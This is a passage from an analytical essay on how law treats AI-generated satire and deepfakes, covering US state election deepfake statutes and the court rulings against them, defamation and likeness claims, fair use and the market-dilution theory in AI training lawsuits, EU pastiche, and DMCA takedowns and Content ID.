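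Several commentators thought the words alone identified the video as satire. The Volokh Conspiracy argued that virtually anyone of reasonable intelligence would realise Harris could not have recorded a script so hostile to herself. *Deepfakes, democracy, and the perils of regulating new communications technologies*, by the free speech organisation FIRE, added that the public now knows what AI can do. It compared this to the public's earlier adjustment to photography, quoting a newspaper that told its readers in 1897 to stop believing that photographs do not lie. On this view, audiences come to judge a recording by its plausibility rather than by how real it looks or sounds.

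Spencer Pratt's defeat in the 2026 Los Angeles mayoral race modestly supports this argument, since we would expect him to lose if people watched his AI videos as entertainment. However, the result cannot show how many viewers recognised the videos as synthetic, because a voter might recognise a fake and still vote for Pratt, or believe one and vote for somebody else.

Implausibility also doesn't help courts when a fake is believable. X Corp.'s *Answering Brief of Plaintiff-Appellee X Corp* (2026), which the owner of the platform X filed in a case about California's deepfake laws, includes some difficult examples. In March 2023 an X user posted AI pictures of police forcefully arresting Donald Trump. In August 2024 an account supporting Harris posted a five-second clip of the vice-presidential candidate JD Vance saying that Democrats attack Republicans as anti-union and "sometimes the shoe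 fits". The clip ended just before he said that this didn't apply to himself or Trump. Every word in it was real, so a program that looked for synthetic speech would have found none.

Photorealism therefore causes the most trouble for dry satire. Viewers can tell that a video of a mayor flying over city hall is satire, but they may not be able to tell when the mayor gives a slightly too honest answer at a press conference. The satirist then depends on a caption or a familiar account name, and viewers may see neither if someone downloads the video and posts it elsewhere.

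A caption can only prevent mistaken belief. In the example of the captioned nude, viewers learn from the word "satire" that the politician did not pose. That makes a defamation claim difficult, but the picture still humiliates the politician. Legislatures have begun to treat that humiliation as a separate wrong, as Minnesota did in its ban on nudification.

### Parody clauses in election deepfake laws

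American states began writing laws against election deepfakes in 2019. Stewart and Littau, in *The Right to Lie with AI?*, counted at least 20 states with such laws by 2025. Most legislatures knew they were regulating political speech, which the First Amendment protects more strongly than almost any other kind, and added clauses for satire and parody.

California's 2019 law exempted parody and satire outright, and Michigan and New Mexico later wrote exemptions too. Minnesota made no exception, according to FIRE, although its law covers only fakes that a reasonable person would believe. A Georgia bill that died in the state senate in 2024 exempted satire, parody and any activity the First Amendment protects. Stewart and Littau call that last clause circular because it left people to work out for themselves what the Constitution already allowed.

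In September 2024 California tried two other approaches. Both laws covered "materially deceptive" audio and video, meaning digitally created or altered material that a reasonable person would wrongly take for an authentic record. This definition resembles the defamation test, but the laws applied it to speech that might not be defamatory.

- AB 2839 applied to people who distributed such material from 120 days before an election until 60 days after it, if the material was reasonably likely to harm a candidate's reputation or chances. Satire and parody escaped only if they carried a label stating that someone had manipulated them "for purposes of satire or parody". Anyone who received the material could sue.
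- AB 2655 applied to platforms with at least a million users in California. They had to answer users' reports within 36 hours, and to remove some deceptive election content within 72 hours and label the rest. This law exempted satire and parody without requiring a label.

An earlier version of AB 2839 exempted satire completely. According to *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), a case page from the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute (HLLI), which represents Kohls, legislators coordinated with Newsom's office to replace the exemption with the labeling requirement. The Volokh Conspiracy warned that a judge might read this change as a sign that the legislature wanted the law to cover a good deal of satire.

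Kohls sued on the day Newsom signed the laws. X, Rumble (a video platform) and the Babylon Bee (a satirical news site) sued later. Federal judge John Mendez blocked most of AB 2839 in October 2024 and issued final rulings against both laws in August 2025, with a different reason for each.

Mendez struck down AB 2655 without ruling on free speech. He held that it conflicted with Section 230, a federal statute that protects platforms from liability as publishers of what their users post. California appealed in September 2025, and both sides had filed their main briefs by March 2026. The state argues, as X Corp. quotes it, that AB 2655 does not treat platforms as publishers, because they have "no editorial discretion" about content that meets the law's definition and must remove or label it when someone reports it.

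X answered that somebody must first decide whether a video meets the definition and whether it is satire. Mendez had also found that the 2026 elections involved at least 866 candidates covered by the law, and that no platform could be expected to know everything each of them had or had not said. California's account works for a fake that the platform has already identified correctly, but it applies poorly to the Harris video. When Mendez asked the state's lawyers whether that video was materially deceptive under AB 2839, which has a nearly identical definition, they would not commit to an answer.

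### Why the compulsory satire label failed

California had serious reasons for passing AB 2839. Before the 2024 New Hampshire primary, voters received robocalls in which a fake Joe Biden voice told them not to vote. The state's expert testified that political deepfakes can change whether and how people vote, and that they spread too quickly for governments to correct them. Mendez accepted that California had a compelling interest in protecting its elections. The dispute was about whether the state could protect them with less damage to lawful speech.

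The state's lawyers argued that the law barely affected real satire, because satire is not presented as an authentic record. They compared the label it required to the campaign finance disclosures the Supreme Court has allowed, which show voters who paid for an advertisement. The Washington Stand quoted a spokesperson for Newsom who referred to "commonsense labeling requirements".

Mendez rejected these arguments in *Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment (AB 2839)* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, 2025). On the first point, he found that ordinary people had mistaken the plaintiffs' videos for real ones and that an AI copy of a politician's voice could "falsely appear" authentic. This part of his reasoning is less convincing, because the statute referred to a reasonable person, and under *New Times* a few deceived viewers do not show what such a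 person would believe. The Volokh Conspiracy's reading, that recognisable satire needed no label, follows the text more closely.

But a satirist could not safely rely on that reading. The governor had said the Harris video was illegal, and the state's lawyers would not say it was lawful. Any viewer could sue, and the satirist would need a lawyer even to win. Mendez expected anyone making political satire with AI to feel compelled to add the label.

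The label was unusually intrusive because its text had to be at least as large as the largest other text in the video and stay on screen throughout. It would have filled the whole frame in Kohls's video, according to Techdirt's *Court Quickly Rejects California’s Deepfake Law As Blatantly Unconstitutional*, which quotes at length from the 2024 ruling.

California offered to give up the size requirement, but Mendez found that a smaller label would also fail. Courts presume that speakers know best what they want to say and how to say it, and he thought this mattered especially in comedy, where a compulsory announcement would "kill the joke". *Hustler* had printed a disclaimer too, but the magazine chose the words and put them in small type where they did not spoil the imitation. Mendez also objected that if only the label requirement survived, satirists would have to label their work while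 people who made fakes to deceive would not.

The wider law also punished fakes that harmed a candidate but not fakes that flattered one, which Mendez treated as viewpoint discrimination. It required a prediction about electoral harm that he considered too vague. An invented video of a candidate calling for open borders, for example, might offend some voters and attract others. He suggested narrower laws, such as a ban on false information about when and where to vote, or a law that let only injured candidates sue.

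The most debatable part of the ruling is Mendez's confidence in counter-speech (replies and corrections). He relied on evidence that tools such as Community Notes, which lets X users attach corrections to posts, already work at scale. The state's expert had said that corrections come too late. Mendez did not need to settle this dispute in general, because the state had the burden of proving that milder measures would fail.

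Courts may be more likely to uphold other kinds of label. Stewart and Littau consider disclosure the part of these laws most likely to survive, because it adds information without suppressing the speech. Wisconsin requires political advertisements to disclose AI-generated content. General duties like this one and the EU's disclosure duty for deepfakes do not single out humour. FIRE objects that such labels would also apply to an AI-generated shot of a cornfield and could teach viewers to distrust accurate advertisements. A person who wants to deceive voters can also leave the label off.

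### Rulings in other states

In 2026, a federal court heard a challenge to Montana's law on AI-generated political content. For 60 days before an election, the law prohibited AI-generated material that depicted a candidate or party with intent to injure their reputation or otherwise deceive voters, unless it carried a disclaimer (MediaPost, *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules*, 2026). Dan Bartel, a former state senator, and his political committee had sent out mailers with altered photographs that showed three candidates holding pride flags and wearing buttons with their preferred pronouns (KTVQ, *Montana law restricting AI-generated political content heard in federal court*, 2026). The candidates complained to the state's election regulator, and Bartel sued in May.

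These mailers are a harder case than the Harris video because politicians do hold pride flags, so a reader could easily mistake the pictures for real photographs. But one day before the August hearing, the regulator conceded that the mailers were protected satire, according to HLLI, which also represented Bartel here.

Judge Susan Watters blocked enforcement in September. AI Challenge Watch, a site that tracks lawsuits against AI laws, summarises her reasoning in *Accountability in State Government v. Knudsen*. She accepted the state's interest in fair elections, as Mendez had, but found that the law discriminated by content and viewpoint and was broader than necessary. That reasoning does not depend on whether readers recognised the satire, so it could also protect political material that fools people.

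The Washington Times (2026) reported that another federal judge struck down Hawaii's ban on "materially deceptive" election media in January 2026, after the Babylon Bee sued. The Bee then sued New Mexico in August 2026. New Mexico's law relies on a disclaimer and exempts satire, so the case may show whether a milder law than California's can survive a challenge by satirists.

Minnesota's law, which lacks a satire exemption, has lasted longer. In February 2026 a federal appeals court refused to suspend it while state representative Mary Franson challenges it. Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026) reports that Franson waited 16 months after the law passed to ask for an injunction. The delay undercut her claim of urgency, so the decision is weak evidence on whether the ban is constitutional.

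### The villain mayor

If the mayor in the villain video freezes the river with a ray gun and laughs, a defamation claim would fail even without a caption. The video reproduces the mayor's face perfectly, but a reasonable viewer would know that the scene isn't real.

The result could change if the villain boasts about taking money from a named property developer, because some viewers may believe the bribe happened even though they know the ray gun is invented. A court would ask whether a reasonable person would take the boast as a factual accusation, considering the whole video and what people already knew about the mayor. If so, the mayor would still have to prove that the creator knew the boast would be taken as fact or recklessly ignored that possibility. A caption reading "satire" would help the creator but would not settle the matter if the rest of the video amounted to a serious accusation.

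On the likeness claim, the creator would cite *Winter*, where the comic's artists had also turned the brothers into villains. The mayor would answer that those artists redrew the brothers as half-worms, whereas the AI system copied the mayor's face exactly. The creator has the better argument, because the video puts the mayor in a role far from ordinary politics, while the game company had shown musicians playing music. California's exemption for public affairs would further weaken the mayor's claim.

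Election law would add some risk if the mayor were running for office. A creator in California could argue that no reasonable person would mistake the video for an authentic record, and could cite the ruling against AB 2839. But Mendez's injunction protects only Kohls, the Babylon Bee and one other plaintiff, and Watters's protects only Bartel and his committee. Anyone else would have to raise the same constitutional arguments in their own case.

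## What volume changes and what it does not

The narrow injunctions in California and Montana are typical of courts, which settle one dispute at a time between the parties. Generative AI strains this case-by-case approach because one person can now make more songs and videos in an afternoon than courts rule on in a year.

People who worry about this volume may be making any of three claims. The first is that there are too many cases for anyone to judge. The second is that harm adds up across works that are each tolerable, so a judge who looks at them one at a time will miss it. The third is that machines produce parodies no person intended, so there is no speaker whose purpose could justify the borrowing.

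### How much content there is

Nobody has counted all synthetic content, and the available figures cover single services over short periods. One of the best documented cases is Grok, the chatbot built into X. Around New Year 2026, many X users asked Grok to undress people in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, randomly sampled 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images Grok produced over 11 days, and estimated that about 3 million of the total were sexualised. The New York Times estimated that at least 1.8 million of the 4.4 million images produced over nine days were sexualised pictures of women.

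The two estimates of the sexualised share are roughly 65% and 41%. Sampling error explains little of this gap, since a random sample of 20,000 has a margin of error below one percentage point. The campaign group also counted pictures of men and children, and people can disagree about what makes a picture sexualised. Neither figure measures how many images were unlawful, because a sexualised picture may show a consenting adult or an invented person.

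Google's figures count complaints from copyright owners, who ask the company to remove links from its search results, mostly because the links lead to pirated copies. Van der Sar, in *Google's Frozen DMCA Report Misses 3.4 Billion URLs, Raw Data Shows*, added up the raw data to 28 November 2026 and found that owners and their agents had reported 21.3 billion web addresses, including 5.25 billion in 2026.

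These totals depend heavily on a few senders. Link-Busters, a company that works for book publishers, reported about 10 million addresses a day in late September 2026 and only 481 on 4 October, although piracy continued that day. Aylo, the owner of Pornhub, reported 130 million addresses in November. In each month since May, at least 80% of the addresses it reported were not in Google's search index. Google accepts such reports and blocks the pages in advance.

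Many complaints also raise the same legal question. Anna's Archive, a pirate library, appears in the 2026 data under three web addresses, each with about 84 million reported links. The near-identical totals suggest three copies of one catalogue. Google removed at least 90% of the reported links for each address. Someone who had decided whether the library may distribute a novel at one address would not need to decide again for the same file at the other two.

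### When a rule becomes cheaper than a standard

Kaplow's economic comparison of rules and standards gives the clearest argument that volume favours rules. Since rules cost more to write and standards cost more to apply, the number of cases, *n*, decides which is cheaper overall. The rule is cheaper when:

*n* > (cost of making the rule − cost of making the standard) ÷ (cost of applying the standard − cost of applying the rule)

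Suppose that a detailed copyright rule costs $10 million more to write than a standard that only requires a use to be "fair", and that each decision under the standard costs $50 more than a decision under the rule. The rule becomes cheaper overall after 200,000 cases. If it cost $1 billion more to write, it would become cheaper after 20 million cases, which is a small number for a large platform.

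However, *n* includes only cases that are alike in legally relevant ways. Working out an answer once saves lawmakers effort only if the same answer is right the next time. The links to Anna's Archive meet this condition well. So do many of the Grok images, since a realistic nude of a real person, made without their consent, causes much the same injury whoever the person is. Mocking songs meet it poorly. American law may treat two recordings that use the same melody for the same number of seconds differently, solely because the words of one mock the song and the words of the other mock the mayor.

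The formula also leaves out mistakes. If the rule gets some cases wrong that a judge would get right, the cost of those errors grows with *n*, just as the savings do. Suppose the rule wrongly removes one extra lawful joke in every 100 cases, and each wrongful removal does $1,000 of harm. The errors then cost $10 a case, the saving falls from $50 to $40, and the rule pays for itself after 250,000 cases instead of 200,000. If each removal does $10,000 of harm, the errors cost $100 a case and the rule never pays for itself, however many cases there are. Volume therefore strengthens the case for a rule only when its errors cost less per case than it saves. Nobody has a reliable estimate of the harm done by removing a lawful joke, so people who agree on every other number can still disagree about the rule.

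Lawmakers can reduce the errors by writing a more detailed rule. Kaplow separates how detailed a law should be from when someone decides its content, so a rule may contain dozens of categories. But each category takes effort to write, which is worthwhile only for situations that come up often. This suggests using rules for common and uniform situations, such as a complete film uploaded without comment, and keeping a standard for the rest.

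Generative AI adds both common and unusual cases. When thousands of people ask for the same kind of picture, they create many similar cases at once. But AI also lets someone make a song about a local councillor for an audience of 20 friends. Nobody would have paid musicians to record that song, and the people who write the rules probably didn't anticipate a case like it.

Rules have another advantage that matters more as the number of speakers grows. Kaplow points out that people are more likely to follow a law if they can easily find out beforehand how it applies to them. Most people who post a parody will never consult a lawyer, and a limit in seconds is easier for them to follow than four factors with no weights. But some will give up lawful jokes because they exceed the limit.

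### Ten minutes a case

YouTube's matching system, Content ID, makes about 2.5 billion copyright claims a year, and uploaders dispute about 12 million of them. Suppose a trained reviewer works 2,000 hours a year and takes ten minutes per claim to watch the upload, compare it with the original, read any explanation and decide. Reviewing every claim would take about 417 million hours, or 208,000 reviewers. Reviewing only the disputes would take 2 million hours, or 1,000 reviewers.

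Ten minutes is a guess, so the table shows how the result changes with it.

| Time per decision | Reviewers for all 2.5 billion claims | Reviewers for 12 million disputes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | about 21,000 | 100 |
| 10 minutes | about 208,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 hour | 1.25 million | 6,000 |

Even at an hour per dispute, review would need only 6,000 people, which a very large company could afford. The claim that there are too many cases to judge is therefore true only if every match counts as a case. Most matches involve somebody's song in somebody else's video, and if the uploader doesn't mind the song's owner earning the advertising money, there is nothing for a judge or reviewer to decide.

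A dispute process works only if people with good objections use it. Uploaders dispute fewer than one claim in 200, but this is poor evidence that they agree with the rest. They may not know that fair use exists, or they may fear losing their accounts. Stephanie Lenz needed a free lawyer and two counter-notices to restore her 29-second clip, and most people would have given up.

If 1% of the 2.5 billion claims were wrong, there would be 25 million wrong claims a year. Even if all 12 million disputes were justified and succeeded, 13 million wrong claims would stand. The true error rate is unknown, and the low number of disputes is not enough to determine it. It depends partly on the base rate, the share of matched videos that are in fact unlawful.

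The law also develops less when people do not contest claims. A legal standard acquires meaning when someone applies it to a case and explains the result, as happened with "transformative" after *Campbell*. American federal courts issued about 33 fair use opinions a year in the recent period that Lerner and colleagues counted, or roughly one for every 360,000 YouTube disputes. Even if a platform's reviewers decided all those disputes correctly, they would not make the law clearer unless the platform published their reasons.

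The number of disputes could rise, too, because uploaders could ask an AI system to draft an objection in seconds. If they disputed 10% of claims, reviewing the 250 million disputes at ten minutes each would take almost 21,000 reviewers. Many of the new objections would be worthless, but some would come from people with Lenz's problem and no lawyer. A platform that made objecting harder in order to save on reviewers would lose valid objections along with the worthless ones.

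### Harm that adds up across tolerable works

American copyright law already takes into account the combined effect of many similar uses. In *Campbell*, the Supreme Court said that judges applying the fourth factor, market effect, must consider both what the defendant has done and whether "unrestricted and widespread conduct" of the same sort would substantially harm the potential market for the original. One student who photocopies a chapter costs the publisher almost nothing, but a judge may consider what would happen if every student did it.

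Volume matters only for the kinds of harm that copyright law counts. If a million people post songs mocking a famous ballad and the public stops taking the ballad seriously, the songwriter still has no claim, because copyright gives no remedy for the effects of criticism. If a million people post sincere versions with new words, each may replace a tiny amount of licensed music. If each clip cost the songwriter one cent, 10 million clips would cost $100,000.

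Volume therefore weakens a fair use defense most when satire borrows a work without commenting on it. When everyone can post free clips that mock the mayor to a famous tune, the songwriter can argue that the practice as a whole replaces licensed music, even if no single clip does. Someone who posts such a clip would then need a stronger reason for choosing that tune.

Market dilution is a broader theory of accumulated harm. Under this theory, AI-generated books can harm an author even if none copies a sentence from the author's work, because readers with so many AI-generated books to choose from buy fewer human-written ones. The illegal act would be the earlier copying of the author's book to train the AI system. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, count more than one hundred pending lawsuits alleging that generative AI infringes copyright, most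 about training.

Bruni reports in *Training on Trial* that the legal scholar Edward Lee traces the theory to public comments on AI and copyright that the U.S. Copyright Office requested in 2023. Federal judge Vince Chhabria considered it in *Kadrey v. Meta* (2025), in which 13 authors sued Meta for training its Llama models on their books. He thought that generative AI could flood markets with endless images, songs and books. When Meta argued that this was the wrong kind of harm for the fourth fair use factor, he replied, "But that can't be right." The Authors Guild quoted the passage with approval.

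Chhabria still ruled for Meta, because the authors had almost no evidence of dilution. According to Mass Law Blog, their complaint did not mention it and they relied mainly on press reports about AI novels on Amazon, while Meta produced data showing that Llama's release had not affected their sales. The training was highly transformative, so the authors needed a decisive win on the fourth factor. But according to the passage quoted in Barry Sookman's *Meta copyright AI success in recent legal battles* (2025), any evidence of dilution that a jury could have used would have sent that factor to trial.

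Chhabria went further and suggested that dilution will make training on copyrighted works illegal in most cases. *Meta prevails on fair use in AI training in Kadrey v. Meta* (2025), from ChatGPT Is Eating the World, a site that tracks AI copyright lawsuits, points out that this was dicta, meaning remarks that were unnecessary to the decision and do not bind other judges.

Judge William Alsup had rejected a similar argument days earlier in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, where the writers who sued predicted an "explosion of works" competing with theirs. According to Cleary Gottlieb's *The Open Questions in US Generative AI Copyright Litigation*, Alsup held that copyright law does not recognise competition from non-infringing works as a harm. Bruni adds that Alsup found the prediction speculative and noted that the writers had not alleged that the system's outputs resembled their books. Alsup compared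 their complaint to objecting that schoolchildren who are taught to write may grow up to write competing books. Daily Journal's *No harm, no win* reports that Chhabria called this comparison "inapt" because a person with an AI system can produce countless works with very little effort.

The two judges disagree about whether quantity can turn a lawful effect into a harm. In May 2025, the month before Chhabria's ruling, the Copyright Office took a position close to his in a report on AI training. It acknowledged that the question was new, but thought the statute's reference to the "effect" of a use on the market was broad enough to include dilution. Bruni thinks the dilution theory conflicts with a basic limit on copyright, which protects an author's expression but not the author's style. If thousands of new detective novels share an author's style but none of the author's sentences or characters,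 each of them is lawful, yet the dilution theory lets the author complain about all of them together.

Alsup's position fits existing law better, since authors have never had a right to be free from lawful competitors. But his schoolchildren analogy assumes that volume makes no difference. Whether it does is a factual question, and neither case had good evidence on it. A useful study would compare sales in genres that AI books have entered heavily with sales in similar genres where they are rare. Press reports about a flood of books on Amazon show how many books exist, but not whether people buy them instead of other books.

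Later decisions have left the question open. In September 2026 the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled against Ross Intelligence, a start-up that had trained a legal search engine on headnotes, the short summaries of legal points that Thomson Reuters writes for its Westlaw database. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* (2026), the court called the dispute "an ordinary copyright case" because Ross wanted to compete directly with Westlaw and used the headnotes for a very similar purpose. That harm comes from one rival product and does not depend on a large volume of outputs. The judges stressed that the case did not involve generative AI, although lawyers expect to test its reasoning in cases that do, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*.

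The music publishers' lawsuit against Anthropic over song lyrics is closer to the example of the mocking song. In October 2026 the judge said that AI-generated "mash-up" lyrics might be fair use and wondered aloud how to "slice and dice" the case, according to Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*. Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'* reports that at another hearing she complained that she could not get clear answers about which categories of output were in dispute.

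Her difficulty shows how case-by-case judgment might adapt to volume. A judge can't read every lyric an AI system writes but can rule on a category, such as lyrics that repeat a song word for word or combine lines from several songs. Courts have already decided some questions at this level. Lemley and Cooper cite a 2024 decision that rejected a claim that every output of a model infringes the books it was trained on, and a November 2025 Munich decision that a model's reproduction of song lyrics did infringe. But a category is useful only if its works are alike, and "mash-up" could cover both a pointed joke and a lazy medley.

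The next major test of dilution is the combined litigation against OpenAI in New York. ChatGPT Is Eating the World reported in *Summary judgment briefing gets pushed back in OpenAI MDL suit* (2026) that the last briefs were due on 6 November 2026, and gave no hearing date. In *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation*, Kang (2026) describes a brief by Authors Alliance, a group of authors who favour wide access to their work, and notes 55 other outside participants. Authors Alliance warns in the brief that a legal rule "does not stay attached to the technology that prompted it". The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, also opposes the theory in *Market Dilution or Market Delusion* (2026), arguing that competition is not infringement.

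The warning matters to parodists because judges apply the same fourth fair use factor to parodies as to AI training. 2 Live Crew's record competed with other records for listeners' time and money. If such general competition counted as market harm, many parodies would cause it. A court could avoid this by explicitly limiting dilution to copying that enables mass production.

Dilution would not make individual outputs illegal. If courts accept the theory, a company may owe damages for copying books to train its system, but courts would still apply the ordinary tests to a detective novel or mocking song that someone writes with it. The theory gives platforms no reason to remove a particular parody.

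Under *Campbell*, courts ask what would happen to the market if conduct like the defendant's became widespread. Defamation and likeness law have no equivalent question. If 10,000 people post obviously impossible videos of the same mayor as a villain, the mayor has 10,000 weak claims that don't combine into a strong one, even if the campaign as a whole makes the job unbearable. Courts have good reason to be cautious about combining them, since politicians could otherwise suppress ridicule by pointing to its popularity. The captioned nude is different because a single copy is already harmful. More copies make the injury worse and reporting them all exhausting, but a legislature can forbid the picture without considering how harm adds up across copies.

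### Parodies that nobody intended

A user who types mocking words and asks an AI system to sing them plainly intends a joke. The intent is doubtful when the user asks for "something funny about the mayor" and posts whatever comes back. Almost no intent remains when an account generates and posts videos every hour without anyone watching them first. The table shows how the tests for parody, pastiche and attacks on public figures would apply to this last account.

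| Legal test | Does the maker's state of mind matter? | The unattended account |
|---|---|---|
| US copyright, parody | No, if people can reasonably perceive a parody | Can qualify |
| EU copyright, parody | Not expressly, but the work must express humour or mockery | Can probably qualify |
| EU copyright, pastiche | No | Can qualify |
| US defamation of public figures | Yes, the publisher must know of the falsehood or be reckless | The claimant must show that a person behind the account knew or was reckless |
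| Montana's election law, now partly blocked | Yes, it requires intent to injure or deceive | Hard to apply |

The lack of intent is a bigger problem for people who sue over harm to their reputation than for people who claim a copyright exception. If an automated account falsely accuses a mayor of bribery, nobody may have known about the accusation until it was online. The mayor's best argument would be that running such an account without checking its posts is itself reckless. That argument gets stronger after the first complaint, because the owner then knows what the software can produce.

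Copyright infringement does not depend on intent, so a user can infringe by accident. AI systems sometimes reproduce training data almost word for word, and Lemley and Cooper describe research that extracted near-exact passages of books from them. A user who asks for a cheerful tune and receives an existing one may never have heard the original. It would be odd to hold that user liable for unintentional copying but deny them the parody exception because they had not intended a parody.

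The strongest support for machine-made works comes from *Pelham II*, because its test for pastiche does not depend on what the maker intended. TechnoLlama, a technology law blog, argued in April 2026 that this removes the usual objection to applying the pastiche exception to AI, which is that machines have no intentions. The blog adds that users often do have intentions. For example, someone who types "a llama by Banksy" is deliberately invoking Banksy.

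The blog's examples show that the exception covers less than it first appears. One is a llama in the style of Gustav Klimt, who died in 1918. The llama needs no exception, because Klimt's paintings are out of copyright in the EU and copyright does not protect style anyway. Another is Superman as painted by Caspar David Friedrich. Friedrich's work is even older, but Superman is still protected, and a caped hero on a misty mountain might well count as an artistic comment on superheroes. By the blog's own account, the exception would not cover a generic fantasy landscape, because it responds to no particular work, or a memorised copy, because copying is not dialogue.

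Migliore (2026), in *From Sampling to Generative AI*, reaches a similar conclusion about the pictures resembling Studio Ghibli's animated films that ChatGPT users made in large numbers in 2025. Many imitated only the studio's style. Others may have used protected elements, such as recognisable characters, and some of those could be pastiches. Migliore is less sure that the test suits AI. Users do not choose the training data, so a prompt may produce a response to a work the user has never seen. The ruling also leaves unclear from whose point of view, or at what stage, a court should look for the dialogue.

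The observer in the CJEU's judgment is a hypothetical person who knows the original, so it should not matter whether the user knows it. But such an observer can find meaning in an accident. A Kraftwerk fan might hear a witty reply to "Metall auf Metall" in a rhythm that an AI system produced by chance, and that could be enough to meet the test as worded. A judge might still give the maker's side less weight in the balance that EU law requires, because nobody was expressing anything and the exception exists partly to protect users' freedom of expression.

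An objective test has practical advantages when there are many works. Justice Kennedy worried in *Campbell* that musicians would invent a parodic purpose after the fact, and an AI system can now write a plausible artistic statement for any picture in seconds. A judge who ignores the maker's explanation and compares the new work with the original cannot be fooled by such a statement. But more works pass an objective test, and the test takes no account of how many pastiches a machine has already made.

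EU law may deal with that through the three-step test, a general limit on copyright exceptions that can deny protection even to a genuine pastiche. The judges did not discuss the test in *Pelham II*. TechnoLlama and Migliore expect it to limit large-scale commercial AI output that replaces the originals in their market. Migliore thinks it may become the main limit, because a flexible definition of pastiche and the lack of an intent requirement leave few others.

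This would bring accumulated harm into European law too, but it is unclear whose output a court should add up. A person who posts one Ghibli-style family portrait does not affect the studio's income, but the company whose system makes millions of them might, especially if people would otherwise have paid artists for the pictures. If a court counted all the portraits against each user, users would lose the exception as soon as a joke became popular. It would make more sense to count them against the company, which profits from the total and can change what its system produces. The European Parliament raised the same tension in a 2026 resolution, discussed by Migliore, that asked the European Commission to prevent infringing AI outputs while keeping lawful exceptions, including pastiche, available to users.

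## Removal first, judgment later

Courts have not settled how to count the output of AI companies, but when someone complains about an upload, the platform has to decide within hours or days whether to leave it online. Since 1998, American copyright law has encouraged platforms to remove first and let the parties argue afterwards. Congress took the same approach to intimate images in 2025, and a Senate bill would extend it to realistic AI copies of anyone's face or voice.

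### Notice, removal and counter-notice

Section 512 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) protects a platform from paying damages for its users' infringements if the platform follows a set procedure.

1. The copyright owner sends a notice that identifies the work and the upload, and states a good-faith belief that neither the owner nor the law authorises the use.
2. The platform promptly removes the upload and tells the uploader.
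3. The uploader may send a counter-notice, stating under penalty of perjury a good-faith belief that the removal was a mistake. The uploader must also give a name and address and accept that a federal court can hear the dispute.
4. The platform forwards the counter-notice to the owner and restores the upload 10 to 14 business days later, unless the owner has sued.

No step requires the platform to decide whether a use is fair. It may reject a notice it thinks is wrong, but it then loses its protection for that upload and may owe damages if a court disagrees. If it removes a lawful parody, the statute shields it from the uploader's claims as long as it handles any counter-notice properly. A cautious company will therefore remove almost anything a complete notice identifies.

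The uploader has reasons not to contest a removal. A counter-notice gives the uploader's home address to the company that complained, and may prompt it to sue. Even over a ten-second joke, a court can award up to $150,000 for each work deliberately infringed.

Under Section 512, anyone who knowingly misrepresents that an upload infringes copyright owes the uploader damages and legal costs. Stephanie Lenz sued Universal under this provision after the company had her video of dancing children removed, and her case determined how much thought a copyright owner must give to fair use before sending a takedown notice.

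### What *Lenz* says about software

*Lenz v. Universal Music Corp* (Tushnet, 2015) quotes the Ninth Circuit's central holding that copyright owners must consider fair use before they send a takedown notice, and that an owner who doesn't may face a trial over whether it honestly believed the use was unlawful. The standard is subjective, so an owner who considers fair use and gets it badly wrong has still complied.

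An owner who sends millions of notices cannot have a lawyer review each one. In its original opinion of September 2015, the court gave such owners some encouragement, saying "without passing judgment" that algorithms seemed to be "a valid and good faith middle ground". It described a program that would select an upload only if the picture and sound both matched the same registered work and nearly the whole upload came from that work. Staff could then review the uploads the program had not selected.

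The judges deleted this passage six months later, in the amended opinion of 17 March 2016, the Ninth Circuit's *Lenz v. Universal Music Corp* (2016). They cut nearly two pages, including the remarks on algorithms and a sentence saying that an owner's consideration of fair use "need not be searching or intensive", according to Fish & Richardson's *Ninth Circuit Issues Amended Opinion in Dancing Baby DMCA Notice and Takedown*. WilmerHale's *"Dancing Baby" Decision Affects DMCA Notice-and-Takedown Provision* (2016) explains that they kept the duty to consider fair use and refused both sides' requests to rehear the case.

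The amended opinion leaves open whether an owner can meet the duty by running a program. A commentary on the trade site Game Developer infers that the judges did not want to endorse automated systems. That is plausible, though they did not forbid them either.

In the deleted passage, the judges had suggested only that software could find copies so complete that fair use was unlikely. Even that passage would not have helped software judge parodies. The mocking song would fail the passage's conditions because the recording is new and the singer is synthetic, so neither picture nor sound would match a registered file.

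### How often notices are mistaken

The best-known study of takedown errors is *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* by Urban, Karaganis and Schofield (2016). The researchers drew a random sample of about 1,800 takedown requests from the more than 108 million that recipients sent over six months to Lumen, a public archive of takedown notices. Most were requests for Google to remove links from its search results. Reviewers compared each request with the material it targeted.

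In about 4% of the requests, the targeted material did not match the work the owner said it had copied. If the sample was representative, there were roughly 4.5 million such mistaken requests in six months. Nearly 30% of the requests were of questionable validity, for reasons such as mismatches, incomplete paperwork and possible fair use. About 7% of all the requests had features that suggested fair use.

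The figure of nearly 30% counts requests that somebody should have examined more closely, and many of those may have been justified. The study is also ten years old and mainly concerns links to pirated files, where parody is rare. It is better evidence that automated senders make identifiable mistakes than of how often they target lawful jokes on YouTube today.

### Content ID

The duty in *Lenz* applies to formal notices under section 512, and few copyright complaints on YouTube are notices of that kind. About 99% go through Content ID, YouTube's matching system, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025*, which draws on YouTube's transparency reports. Content ID is a private arrangement between YouTube and a few thousand approved rightsholders, so a claim does not need the good-faith statement required under section 512.

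Rightsholders can block a matching video, but most prefer to leave it up and collect its advertising income. They did this for more than 90% of claims in 2024, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.2 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2024*.

If Content ID recognised the melody of the mocking song, the song would most likely stay online and the songwriter's publisher would collect the income. An American court might have called the song fair use and let its maker keep all the income. That difference will matter to comedians who earn a living from parodies, though not to most people who post jokes for their friends.

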